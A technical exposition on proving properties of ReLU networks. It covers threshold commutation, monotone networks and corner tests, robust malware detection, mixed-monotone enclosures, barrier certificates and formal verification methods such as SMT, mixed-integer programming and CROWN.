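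Every ReLU network is continuous, so a ReLU network that commutes with all strictly increasing functions also commutes with thresholds. For any threshold function, there is a sequence of strictly increasing functions that approaches it at each input and at the output. The network commutes with every function in the sequence, so by continuity it also commutes with the threshold function.

### From a single neuron to a whole network

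An ordinary neuron does not commute even with simple increasing functions. For example, a neuron that averages two non-negative inputs does not commute with squaring. The average of 0 and 2 is 1, and squaring it gives 1. But squaring the inputs first gives 0 and 4, whose average is 2.

The only weighted sums that commute with every non-decreasing function are those that copy one entry of the input. The output must always be one of the entries, so the all-zeros input forces the added constant to be 0. Inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere force each weight to be 0 or 1, and the all-ones input forces the weights to add up to 1.

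A network made of such neurons can still commute as a whole. The ReLU formula for the maximum, which we have already met, has a counterpart for the minimum:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) and min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a).

The intermediate value b − a is usually not one of the inputs, but the final results are. So a comparator for non-negative numbers needs only three ReLU units, one for the difference and two to carry a and b forward. The 16-wire sorting network with 80 comparators in ten layers becomes a ReLU network with ten hidden layers and 240 units. In exact arithmetic, it sorts every non-negative list because it sorts every binary string. On a real computer, rounding can change a + ReLU(b − a), so that case needs a separate argument.

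A balanced tree of two-input maximums computes the maximum of n numbers in about log₂ n layers, a classical construction that appears in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (2026). The shortest-path network of Bhattacharjee and colleagues also takes a maximum of two numbers at each step. Their certificate includes a check of this step on every pair of whole numbers in its range, about 16.8 million pairs. Given a proof that the step commutes with every non-decreasing function, checking only the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) would be enough.

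Training is unlikely to produce such a network by chance, because the weights must cancel exactly. If the weight on the ReLU is 1.001 instead of 1, the network returns 1.001 on (0, 1), which is neither of its inputs. Proving that a trained network commutes is a separate problem, but a designer can avoid it by using units that commute by construction.

### Networks of minimum, maximum and sorting units

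A network made only of minimums, maximums and sorting units commutes with every non-decreasing function, however it is trained. The characterisation implies that such a network can't add, count or measure a difference, and that raising an input can never lower its output.

Supplying each input x together with its complement 1 − x makes such a network more expressive, but the guarantee no longer holds. For example, the function max(x, 1 − x) returns 1 on both binary inputs, so it passes every binary test for the constant 1, but it returns 1/2 when x is 1/2.

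Other designs add trainable numbers to the units. The rank filters of Marcondes and colleagues subtract a learned offset from each pixel in the window and then take the k-th smallest result. A single filter with whole-number offsets still decomposes into binary filters, but the thresholds apply to the pixels after subtraction. The whole network commutes with adding the same constant to every pixel, but no longer with every threshold function.

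These filters are also difficult to train. The output depends on only one pixel of the window at a time, so a training step usually adjusts only one offset. In an experiment on finding blood vessels in retinal images, ordinary training left 75 per cent of the offsets unchanged. Marcondes and colleagues kept the exact filter for computing outputs but replaced its derivative with a smoother one that spreads each adjustment across the window. The share of unchanged offsets fell below 0.1 per cent, and accuracy rose from 92.5 to 93.0 per cent. On two sets of small images, their best exact networks removed added noise better than networks of smoothed minimums and maximums at all five noise levels.

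Sorting units are also useful in networks that must be stable under small changes to the input. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) consider networks in which changing every input by at most ε changes each output by at most ε. The usual way to guarantee this is to require the absolute values of each neuron's weights to add up to at most 1. The maximum of two inputs a and b is stable, but computing it as a + ReLU(b − a) breaks this rule, because b − a has the weights 1 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 2.

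Zhang and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of such neurons solves the problem. If a network obeys the rule and applies a stable function to each neuron's sum, then for some choice of d inputs between 0 and 1, its output differs from a given order statistic by at least 1/2 − 1/(2d). For 16 inputs this bound is about 0.47, only slightly below the maximum error of 0.5 from always answering 1/2.

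Units that sort their inputs avoid this limit, but networks built from small ones must be deep. MaxMin networks sort pairs of values between weighted sums. On 784 inputs, a four-layer MaxMin network differs from any given order statistic by at least 0.49 somewhere. For d inputs, depth proportional to log d is enough for order statistics, but representing every Boolean function takes depth proportional to d.

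SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues propose, sorts the values in a layer and then takes weighted sums of the sorted list. On handwritten digits, they proved that 93.4 per cent of the test images keep the correct classification when every pixel changes by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On small colour photographs, they certified 40.4 per cent for changes of up to 8/255. These proofs rely on the stability bound, not on binary tests. SortNet's weighted sums do not commute with thresholds, so testing it only on inputs made of zeros and ones is not sufficient.

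*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a network with an attention layer that receives the input's numbers only through comparisons. For each pair of items, the layer counts the third items that pass learned tests, then outputs only whether one count is larger than, smaller than or equal to another. The network's answers provably stay the same if we replace the input's numbers with any others in the same order.

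Mohsenvand tested the layer on 12 textbook algorithms whose results depend only on how the input numbers compare, and it was right on every test input for nine of them. This doesn't prove the layer correct on those nine, because even though the exact numbers don't matter, every ordering would need to be tested. For 16 different numbers, that means 16! lists, compared with 65,534 binary strings for a min-max function. The layer's computation also grows with the cube of the number of items, and it can't determine whether a system of parity equations has a solution.

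### Commuting up to an error

A trained network may commute only approximately. Suppose a network with n inputs and n outputs is meant to sort, and it commutes with threshold functions up to an error e below 1/2. On each output wire, the value from thresholding the inputs before running the network then differs by at most e from the value from running the network first and thresholding its output.

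Suppose the network missorts some list. As in the exact proof, thresholding its output at a suitable cut-off puts a 1 above a 0. When the network runs on the thresholded list, it therefore puts a value of at least 1 − e above a value of at most e, so it missorts this binary string by at least 1 − 2e. For e = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.8, which is easy to notice. If none of the 2ⁿ binary strings produces such a gap, the network's output is in order on every input.

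A network that copies its first input to every wire passes the order test, so that test alone doesn't show that a network sorts. We can exclude such networks by comparing each output with the correct bit. If any output is on the wrong side of some cut-off, then on the corresponding binary string it differs from the correct bit by at least 1 − e.

If the definition allows every real number as a cut-off, the assumption is no weaker than exact commutation. Suppose the network returns 0.9 on a binary string where the correct output is 1. The cut-off 0.95 leaves the string unchanged, so the network still returns 0.9, but thresholding the output gives 0. The error is 0.9, which is above 1/2. For whole-number inputs, we can avoid this by using only cut-offs halfway between whole numbers. The theorem then guarantees that the outputs are in order after rounding to the nearest whole number.

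The bound e must hold on all inputs, and binary tests can't establish that it does. For example, g(a, b) = a + 1.001 ReLU(b − a) approximates the maximum of a and b. Its results on binary inputs are the same whatever larger range of inputs is allowed, but e depends on that range. For whole numbers from 0 to 100, g is never wrong by more than 0.1, so rounding always corrects it, and e is only 0.001. If the inputs may go up to 1,000, the pair (0, 600) gives 600.6, which rounds to 601. The cut-off 600.5 turns this output into 1 but turns the inputs into (0, 0), on which g returns 0, so the error is 1.

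Measuring e for every list and cut-off would take more work than testing the specification on every list. For a proof, the bound has to come from analyzing the weights, not from sampling lists.

### Scaling, shifting and reordering

Many networks commute with a smaller family of transformations. A ReLU network with no added constants commutes with multiplication by any positive number c, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) and weighted sums scale in the same way. If such a network f has one input, then f(x) = x f(1) when x is positive, f(x) = |x| f(−1) when x is negative, and f(0) = 0. Testing f at 1 and −1 therefore determines it on the whole line. For example, if f(−1) = 2, then f(−5) = 10.

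With two inputs, scaling determines f along each ray from the origin once we know its value at one point of the ray, but different rays remain independent. The bump that showed why passing tests proves nothing by itself has a version without constants:

ReLU(x − ay) − 2 ReLU(x − (a + h)y) + ReLU(x − (a + 2h)y).

For positive y, this is nonzero only when x/y lies between a and a + 2h. We can choose a and h to make this range fit between any two directions we test, so no finite test set is sufficient for all networks of this kind.

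Suppose f also commutes with adding the same constant to every input, as both the average and the maximum do. If f takes two inputs, two tests are then enough to determine it. For example, (3, 7) is 4 times (0, 1) with 3 added to each entry, so f(3, 7) = 4 f(0, 1) + 3. Similarly, f(1, 0) determines f whenever the first input is larger, and if the inputs are equal, f returns their common value. With three different inputs, the ratio of the gaps between them can still take any value, so infinitely many cases remain.

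A permutation-invariant network gives the same output when its inputs are reordered, so it needs only one test for each multiset (a collection where repetition matters but order does not). For four tokens from a vocabulary of 64, this reduces the number of tests from about 16.8 million to C(67, 4) = 766,480. For ten tokens, the number falls from about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ to about 6.2 × 10¹¹, which would take about a week at a million tests per second.

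A network is permutation-invariant by construction if it applies the same function to each token and then adds the results. Most transformers are not permutation-invariant because they use each token's position. Even without position information, a transformer that reads its answer at the last position may treat the last token differently. With four tokens, such a network is invariant only to reordering the first three, which leaves 64 × C(66, 3) = 2,928,640 cases.

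Reversible symmetries can shrink a finite test set by a factor of at most the number of transformations they include. *Permutation Invariance of Deep Neural Networks with ReLUs* (Mukhopadhyay, Madhukar and Srivas, 2021) gives the example of a network that takes the four hands in a game of bridge and decides which team can bid game. Exchanging the hands of two partners should not change the decision. The two partnerships allow four arrangements, so the symmetry reduces the roughly 5.4 × 10²⁸ possible deals by a factor of only four. Thresholds can shrink the test set much more because they are not reversible, and infinitely many lists can produce the same binary string.

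Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also allow a tolerance M, so that reordering the inputs may change each output by up to M. If they can prove this bound for a classifier, testing one ordering of each multiset is still enough, provided the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than 2M in each test. Reordering can lower the correct class's score by at most M and raise another's by at most M, so the correct class still has the highest score.

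## How few tests does a monotone network need?

A monotone network never lowers its output when an input rises. Unlike a min-max network, it can add, scale and count, so monotonicity allows many more useful functions. Two tests are still enough to bound the output on a whole box of inputs, however many inputs the network has. Finding the output at every point of the box takes far more tests.

### The corner rule

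Suppose each input x_i may take any value from l_i to u_i. These ranges form a box, with lowest corner l = (l₁, …, l_n) and highest corner u = (u₁, …, u_n). Going from l to any point x in the box raises some inputs and lowers none, and so does going from x to u. So if f is monotone,

f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u).

Both bounds are exact, because l and u are in the box. Testing these two corners is therefore enough to check that the output stays between two limits, and a failed test is always a real violation. If only the upper limit matters, one test at u is enough. A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, but none except l and u need testing.

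For example, consider a network with two inputs x and y between 0 and 1 that computes

h₁ = ReLU(x + 2y − 1), h₂ = ReLU(3x + y − 2), f = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1.

At (0, 0) both hidden values are 0, so f = 1. At (1, 1) both are 2, so f = 7. The output therefore lies between 1 and 7 on the whole square, even though both ReLUs switch on and off inside it. A smaller box gives a narrower range. If x is at least 0.5 and y at most 0.5, the lowest and highest corners are (0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the output lies between 1 and 4.5.

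A monotone network's output can rise steeply between two tests, but it always stays between the outputs at those tests. The network therefore can't have the kind of hidden bump that defeats testing in general, because its output would have to fall on the far side of the bump.

### Building a monotone network

The example is monotone because it has no negative weights. Raising an input can't lower any weighted sum in the first layer, and ReLU never gives a larger sum a smaller output. The next layer therefore receives values at least as large as before, and the same argument applies to it. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this proof for networks with one input, and the same proof works for any number of inputs. The added constants can be negative because they don't depend on the inputs.

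*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) traces this method to Archer and Wang in 1993 and calls it the oldest and simplest way to make a network monotone. Joseph Sill's *Monotonic Networks* (1997) instead used maximums and minimums of weighted sums with non-negative weights.

*Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) points out that non-negative weights are sufficient but not necessary for monotonicity. The formula max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) contains a negative weight but computes a monotone function. Using the corner rule on such a network requires a separate proof that it is monotone, which is itself a verification problem.

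The sign constraint also limits what a network can compute. A function is convex if its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. ReLU is convex, and so is a ReLU network with no negative weights after its first layer. Many monotone functions are not convex, such as min(x, 1) for x between 0 and 2, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If a convex function g is always within e of min(x, 1) on this interval, then g(0) is at most e and g(2) is at most 1 + e, so by convexity g(1) is at most 1/2 + e. But g(1) must also be at least 1 − e, so e is at least 1/4. Such a network therefore has an error of at least 1/4 somewhere on the interval, however it is trained.

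Runje and Shankaranarayana removed this limit in 2023 by giving some neurons the mirrored activation −ReLU(−z), which leaves negative numbers unchanged and replaces positive ones with 0. One such neuron can compute min(x, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with no negative weights. Networks that mix the two kinds of neuron can approximate any continuous monotone function. Bounded activations such as the sigmoid also avoid the convexity limit, but *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) warns that poor starting weights can make the gradients that guide training vanish. Limiting the depth of a non-negative network also restricts which monotone functions it can represent, according to a 2022 result by Mikulincer and Reichman cited in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026).

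Training must keep the weights non-negative, and the method used affects accuracy. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, let the stored weights take any sign and use their absolute values when computing the output. In a preliminary experiment, they instead reset negative weights to zero every 30 passes through the data. After 120 passes, 32.3 per cent of the weights were exactly zero, and the R² score, which is 1 for perfect predictions, had fallen from 0.98 to 0.76. The weights also need to start small, because non-negative weights can't cancel each other and the sums would otherwise grow from layer to layer.

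### Attackers who can only add

The corner rule can protect a malware detector against a common attack. A detector typically records which features a program has, such as the permissions it requests, and flags the program if a score exceeds a cut-off. Removing code may break the malware, but an attacker can easily add harmless content until the score drops.

If each addition can only change features from 0 to 1, the original program is the lowest corner of a box that contains every version the attacker can make. With 10,000 possible features, a program that has 200 of them has 2⁹⁸⁰⁰ such versions. If the detector is monotone and flags the original, it flags them all, so one run on the original is enough to certify every version.

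In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues tried this on MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. They added an unused section to each of 1,000 malicious files and filled it with bytes chosen to lower the score. The attack succeeded on 95.4 per cent of files against the ordinary network and on 0.6 per cent against a version with non-negative weights.

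The second figure should have been zero. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special end-of-file value, which it had learned to treat as slight evidence of malware. The added section replaced some of the padding, so the attack removed evidence as well as adding it. This put the attacked file outside the box that the certificate covers. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing this by forcing the network to represent padding as zero.

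When there was no attack, the protection reduced accuracy from 94.1 to 89.4 per cent, mostly because the network missed more malware. On a 2006 collection of emails, adding seven words got every spam message past an ordinary filter. A non-negative filter was immune, but its accuracy was 82.6 per cent, compared with 96.5 for the ordinary filter. In the same month, Kouzemtchenko's *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) also started from a fully resistant non-negative network, then tried softer constraints to recover the lost accuracy.

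Later work suggests that the loss comes more from the choice of features than from monotonicity. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one by transforming its features. So if an accurate robust detector exists, an equally accurate monotone one does too.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents a detector for Android apps that learns such a transformation. An unrestricted network, which need not be monotone, turns each feature into a list of numbers. The detector takes the largest value in each position across these lists, then sums them with non-negative weights. Adding a feature can't lower any of these maximum values, so it can't lower the final score.

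Herzog and colleagues tested it on apps from Google Play over 30 months, against five attacks that could each insert up to 100 fragments of benign code. None succeeded, as the proof guarantees. They also report that it had the best detection performance under attack of all the detectors they compared, and state-of-the-art performance when there was no attack. The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or disguise features, or malware that the detector misses even before any code is inserted.

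### Checking a bound and identifying a function

Two tests can prove a bound, but they usually don't determine the function between the corners. The number of tests needed to do that is easiest to see for monotone Boolean functions, which take n inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1.

Each test of such a function also determines its value on other strings. If f returns 1 on a string, it returns 1 on every string obtained by changing zeros to ones. If it returns 0, it returns 0 on every string obtained by changing ones to zeros. To prove that f equals a given monotone function, we therefore only need to test the strings where the correct answer is 1 but changing any single 1 to 0 makes the answer 0, and the strings where the correct answer is 0 but changing any single 0 to 1 makes the answer 1.

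The size of the boundary depends on the specification. For "at least one of the ten inputs is 1", the boundary consists of the all-zeros string and the ten strings with a single 1, so eleven tests are enough. For "at least six of the ten inputs are 1", it consists of all C(10, 5) = 252 strings with five ones and all C(10, 6) = 210 strings with six. All 462 tests are necessary, because a function that is wrong on just one of those strings is still monotone.

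Georges Hansel proved in 1966 that this is the worst case, even if we don't know in advance which monotone function we are testing. For even n, C(n, n/2) + C(n, n/2 + 1) tests are always enough to identify the function if we choose each test after seeing the earlier results. For n = 10, that is 462 of the 1,024 strings.

The proof divides the strings into C(n, n/2) chains, as in the count of lists needed to test a sorting network. Each step along a chain changes one 0 to a 1. Suppose a, b and c are three consecutive strings in a chain. Exactly one other string, b′, lies between a and c, and Hansel constructed the chains so that b′ belongs to a shorter chain than b. If we work through the chains from shortest to longest, we already know f(b′) when we reach a, b and c. If f(b′) = 1, then f(c) = 1, and if f(b′) = 0, then f(a) = 0.

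So three consecutive strings in a chain are never all unknown. Any strings known to give output 0 are at the bottom of the chain and any known to give output 1 are at the top, so the unknown strings are consecutive and number at most two. For n = 10, 42 chains have a single string and 210 are longer, which gives at most 42 + 2 × 210 = 462 tests.

Min-max networks are monotone, so proving that one with ten inputs meets its specification takes at most 462 binary tests, instead of the 1,022 counted in the previous section. The number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, reaching 352,716 for 20 inputs. With real-valued inputs, no finite list of tests is enough to identify every monotone function, because the function can rise anywhere between two tests that gave different results.

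### Smoothness as the alternative

A common alternative to monotonicity is a limit on how fast the output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing every input by at most r changes the output by at most Lr. Every ReLU network has such a constant, and knowing it rules out tall, narrow bumps, because multiplying a bump's height by a million also multiplies its slope by a million.

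Suppose L = 1, each input ranges from 0 to 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds some limit. We can divide each range into five equal parts and test the centre of every resulting cell. No input is more than 0.1 from the nearest centre, so the proof is complete if the output at every centre is at least 0.1 below the limit.

This takes 5ⁿ tests, which is 25 for two inputs, about 9.8 million for ten and about 9.5 × 10¹³ for twenty. No arrangement of the tests avoids the exponential growth, because a function with L = 1 can have an undetected peak 0.1 high in any gap of this size. For a monotone function, one test at the highest corner gives the same bound.

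### Differences of monotone networks

Many functions rise and then fall, so no monotone network can approximate them well. A mixed-monotone function is one that we can write as d(x, x), where d(x, y) never falls when x rises and never rises when y rises. The simplest kind is a difference f = g − h of two monotone functions. On a box with corners l and u, the smallest possible value of g is g(l) and the largest possible value of h is h(u), so f can't be below g(l) − h(u). By the same reasoning for the upper limit,

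g(l) − h(u) ≤ f(x) ≤ g(u) − h(l).

Fingerhut and colleagues build networks this way, from two subnetworks with non-negative weights. Running both subnetworks at l and at u takes two forward passes through the whole network and gives an enclosure, an interval guaranteed to contain every output.

Unlike the bounds for a monotone network, this interval can be wider than the true range. Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two ways of writing the same function give different enclosures:

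| g(x) | h(x) | g and h at 0 | g and h at 2 | Enclosure of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 max(x − 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −2 to 2 |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 to 1 |

The true range is 0 to 1, but neither enclosure shows that f is never negative. If we split the domain at 1, the decomposition in the second row gives the exact range, 0 to 1, on each half.

The method needs the separate values of g and h, not just the output of f. Here f is 0 at both corners, so its outputs there can't distinguish it from the constant function 0. We can write any ReLU network as a difference of monotone functions by adding a large enough multiple of x₁ + … + x_n and subtracting it again. The enclosure is always valid, but a large multiple may make it too wide to prove anything.

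Fingerhut and colleagues prove how narrow the enclosure can be. Any sequence of points in the box along which no input decreases gives a sum of the absolute changes in f from each point to the next. The total variation of f is the smallest number that no such sum exceeds. The width of the enclosure is the growth of g from l to u plus the growth of h. From each point in a sequence to the next, g and h together grow by at least the absolute change in f, so the width is at least the total variation.

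A decomposition with this minimum width always exists. If v(x) is the total variation of f between l and x, then g = (v + f)/2 and h = (v − f)/2 are both monotone, and the width is v(u). In the example, f rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the minimum width is 2. The formula gives g = min(x, 1) and h = max(x − 1, 0), which is the better decomposition above.

It is usually impractical to compute v for a large network. Fingerhut and colleagues instead add the width of the enclosure to the quantity that training minimises. They compared the accuracy of their networks, trained without this penalty, with that of unconstrained networks on a wavy function of one variable, a pendulum, and a pair of connected water tanks:

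| Task | Layers | R², unconstrained | R², mixed-monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable function | 2 | 0.9837 | 0.9858 |
| One-variable function | 4 | 0.9998 | 0.9895 |
| One-variable function | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9964 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 0.9942 | 0.9878 |
| Pendulum | 8 | 0.9931 | 0.9868 |
| Water tanks | 3 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |
| Water tanks | 8 | 0.9985 | 0.9984 |

The scores differ by at most about 0.01, but because they are so close to 1, the share of variation left unexplained can differ by a large factor. On the one-variable function, the four-layer mixed-monotone network leaves about 1 per cent of the variation unexplained, roughly fifty times as much as the unconstrained network of the same depth.

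The penalty makes the enclosures much narrower. Without it, a three-layer network for the one-variable function had enclosures 1.82 times as wide as the range of outputs found by sampling. With a moderate penalty, the ratio was 1.004 and accuracy was slightly higher. A penalty twenty times larger reduced R² from 0.988 to 0.939, because the network could then only narrow its enclosures by varying its output less.

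Fingerhut and colleagues also compared the two-pass method with two general-purpose verifiers. CROWN bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions, and α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of those functions to improve the bounds. All three methods enclosed the outputs of the same mixed-monotone networks, trained without the penalty. The table gives the width of each enclosure divided by the sampled range, so 1 is ideal:

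| Layers | Two passes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

Two passes give a poor enclosure for shallow networks, but at eight layers their enclosure is tighter than CROWN's and only 5.1 per cent wider than α-CROWN's. They are also much faster, taking 0.21 milliseconds at eight layers, compared with 54 for CROWN and 4,330 for α-CROWN.

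The advantage comes from the architecture, not from a stronger verification method. Ordinary interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each neuron layer by layer, gives the same enclosure on these networks but takes about eleven times as long. The enclosure bounds the network's output but doesn't prove that the network predicts the real pendulum correctly.

### Safety over unlimited time

The corner rule can also help prove that a system that changes over time never reaches a dangerous state. Suppose a simulator computes the next state f(x) from the current state x, a list of n numbers such as the traffic density on each section of a road. The system is monotone if raising any number in x never lowers any number in f(x). Applying the corner rule at each step shows that the trajectory from the highest starting state stays above all the others. Simulating that trajectory for a thousand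 steps therefore bounds every trajectory over those steps, but not beyond them.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, prove safety for unlimited time with a barrier certificate. In its simplest form, this is a function B of the state, with cut-offs γ ≤ δ < η, that meets three conditions:

- B is at most γ on every starting state.
- B is at least η on every unsafe state.
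- If B is at most δ on a state, it is also at most δ on the next state.

B then starts at or below δ and stays there, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Their main theorem concerns upward-closed unsafe sets, where raising any number in an unsafe state gives another unsafe state. Traffic above a critical density is an example. They prove that a monotone system with such an unsafe set is safe if and only if it has a monotone barrier certificate.

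To see why a safe system has such a B, let D be the set of states that are reachable or lie below a reachable state. Let B be low on D and high elsewhere, which makes it monotone. If D contained an unsafe state, the reachable state above it would be unsafe too, which is impossible in a safe system. If x lies below a reachable state y, then f(x) lies below f(y), which is also reachable, so the system never leaves D.

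Because B and f are both monotone, the three conditions can be checked at finitely many corners. Boxes cover the state space, each with a lowest corner l and a highest corner u. Boxes that cover the starting states must satisfy B(u) ≤ γ, and boxes that cover the unsafe states must satisfy B(l) ≥ η. Every box with B(l) ≤ δ must also satisfy B(f(u)) ≤ δ. This last check is enough for every state x in the box, because if B(x) ≤ δ, then B(l) ≤ δ, so B(f(x)) ≤ B(f(u)) ≤ δ.

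These checks can fail on a safe system if the boxes are too large. Alavi and colleagues can split or shrink the boxes, or use a weaker third condition, which requires B to stay at or below δ only after it has been there for K consecutive states. On a road with two sections, the proof took four boxes with K = 100 and 103,000 with K = 1.

They train a monotone network to serve as B, and a second one as a controller if the system needs one. The training loss is zero exactly when every corner check passes, so a loss of zero is a proof. Training may never reach zero, and then the result is inconclusive. Their architecture, which takes a minimum over several monotone networks, produced certificates within minutes for a 1,000-section road and a 2,000-species population model. An ordinary non-negative network and one of Sill's type produced none within 12 hours.

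Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of simulator queries is O(n), so it grows at most in proportion to n, the number of state variables. The result requires that the number of boxes doesn't depend on n, that refinement shrinks boxes but never splits them, and that there are fixed limits on K, on the number of refinement rounds and on the length of training. The benchmarks don't quite fit the first condition, because covering the unsafe set takes one box for each variable that might exceed its limit. But checking those boxes only requires evaluating B, not querying the simulator.

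The largest example has 13,659 coupled oscillators, connected like the nodes of a power-grid model. Alavi and colleagues trained a controller and proved that it keeps every oscillator's phase within a fixed limit. This took 13,666 samples and about 13 minutes on a laptop. A method based on Lipschitz constants would need at least on the order of 2¹³⁶⁵⁹ samples. Even for a population model with two species, that method used a million samples, compared with nine for the monotone method.

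All of these proofs assume that the simulator is monotone. For the benchmarks, Alavi and colleagues derive monotonicity from the equations, although the training program receives only samples. For the oscillators, raising one phase pulls its neighbours upwards as long as all phases are within π/4 of each other, and a small enough time step prevents overshooting. If the equations are unknown, the certificate depends on an unproved assumption, and random checks of the simulator can only provide statistical evidence for it.

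A companion paper, *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026), requires only the parts of a system to be monotone. Predators and prey, for example, don't form a monotone system, because more predators mean fewer prey. But the prey population becomes a monotone subsystem if its input is the negative of the number of predators. This works whenever the direction of each variable's effect on another never changes. Corner checks then provide a certificate for each part, and a separate condition on the known connections between the parts extends the proof to the whole system.

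## Can it be proved that a trained network meets the assumption?

If a network's design doesn't guarantee that it is monotone or permutation-invariant, any proof that it is has to depend on its weights. Programs called formal verifiers can prove such properties for some trained networks. They rely on the fact that a ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. These programs were designed mainly to prove specifications directly, without tests.

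### Linear pieces and their corners

A ReLU that is on copies its input, and one that is off outputs 0. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the whole network is therefore affine. Consider a network with one input between 0 and 4 and two ReLUs:

f(x) = 1 + ReLU(2x − 2) − ReLU(3x − 6).

The first ReLU switches on at x = 1 and the second at x = 2. The slope is 0 up to 1, then 2 up to 2, then 2 − 3 = −1. A straight line takes its largest and smallest values at its ends, so it is enough to test the two breakpoints and the two ends of the range:

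| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The output therefore always lies between 1 and 3. The same tests show that f is not monotone, because it falls from 3 to 1 between the last two points. Testing 0, 1, 3 and 4 instead would give no value above 2 and miss the peak.

The breakpoints depend on the weights, so retraining the network changes the required tests. The zero-one principle avoids this because the same binary strings can test every comparator network with the same number of wires.

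With several inputs, the pieces are regions with flat sides, and an affine function on such a region takes its largest and smallest values at the corners. The two-ReLU network that illustrated the corner rule divides its input square into four regions, with eight corners in total. Testing all eight shows that the output lies between 1 and 7, the same result that monotonicity gave with two tests.

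Deeper networks can have far more linear pieces than ReLUs. On inputs between 0 and 1, the function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two such peaks, and each further copy doubles the number. Twenty copies use 40 ReLUs but have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 linear pieces. The collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues have 300 ReLUs each, which allows 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off, although most never occur.

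So for any single ReLU network, a finite set of tests is enough to check whether its output stays within given limits over a box of inputs, though the set may be exponentially large. In a trivial sense one test is always enough, because a network that breaks the limits somewhere can be tested at that input, but finding the input is the verification problem itself.

### A tax schedule checked at its breakpoints

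Bhattacharjee and colleagues used breakpoints to certify one of the networks that their language model wrote, which computes income tax under a 2024 rate schedule. The network has a single layer of 32 ReLUs, and income is the only variable for a given filing status, so it has at most 32 breakpoints.

The correct tax is also piecewise linear, with a breakpoint wherever the rate changes. The network's error is therefore linear between neighbouring breakpoints of either function, and is largest at a breakpoint or an end of the range. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated the error at all these points in exact fractions, which took less than five seconds. They proved that the network is within $1.90 of the correct tax for every income from $0 to $2 million, under both filing statuses. A separate bound covers rounding error on a real computer.

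Five more tax networks, written for randomly generated schedules, did not receive such a certificate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran each one on every whole-dollar income and found errors of at most $0.11. This check does not bound the error for incomes between whole dollars.

### Searching the pieces without listing them

Listing every piece is impractical for larger networks, so verifiers try to rule out many pieces at once. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or returns an input that violates it. The small network f can illustrate the three main approaches. Suppose the specification is that f never exceeds 3.

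Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. An SMT solver searches for a violation, here an x between 0 and 4 with f(x) > 3. If both ReLUs are off, f is 1. If only the first is on, x is at most 2 and f = 2x − 1, so f is at most 3. If both are on, x is at least 2 and f = 5 − x, so f is again at most 3. The second can't be on while the first is off, because that would require x to be both at least 2 and at most 1. No case contains a violation, so the specification holds.

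The solver of Katz and colleagues avoids most of this case analysis. It first solves the linear constraints while ignoring the ReLUs, then repairs any ReLU whose output doesn't match its input, and splits into cases only if the repairs keep failing. Other solvers also record combinations of ReLU states that they have ruled out. For example, once such a solver finds that the second ReLU can't be on while the first is off, it skips every later case with that combination.

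Mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU with a switch s that is either 0 or 1. If a ReLU has input z, which is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

With s = 1 these constraints force y = z, and with s = 0 they force y = 0. A standard optimiser can then maximise the output of the whole network. It usually begins by letting the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but may overestimate the maximum. For f, this first step gives 4, and fixing the switches at 0 or 1 lowers it to the true maximum, 3.

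Bound propagation computes an enclosure layer by layer. For f, each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 6, so plain intervals put f between −5 and 7. This range is much too wide because the calculation doesn't account for both ReLUs depending on the same x.

Linear bounds keep track of that dependence. On this range, ReLU(2x − 2) is never above 1.5x, and ReLU(3x − 6) is never below a(3x − 6) for any a between 0 and 1. Therefore

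f(x) ≤ 1 + 1.5x − a(3x − 6).

With a = 0 or a = 1, the right-hand side can reach 7. With a = 1/2, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 4. α-CROWN differs from CROWN in choosing such slopes well.

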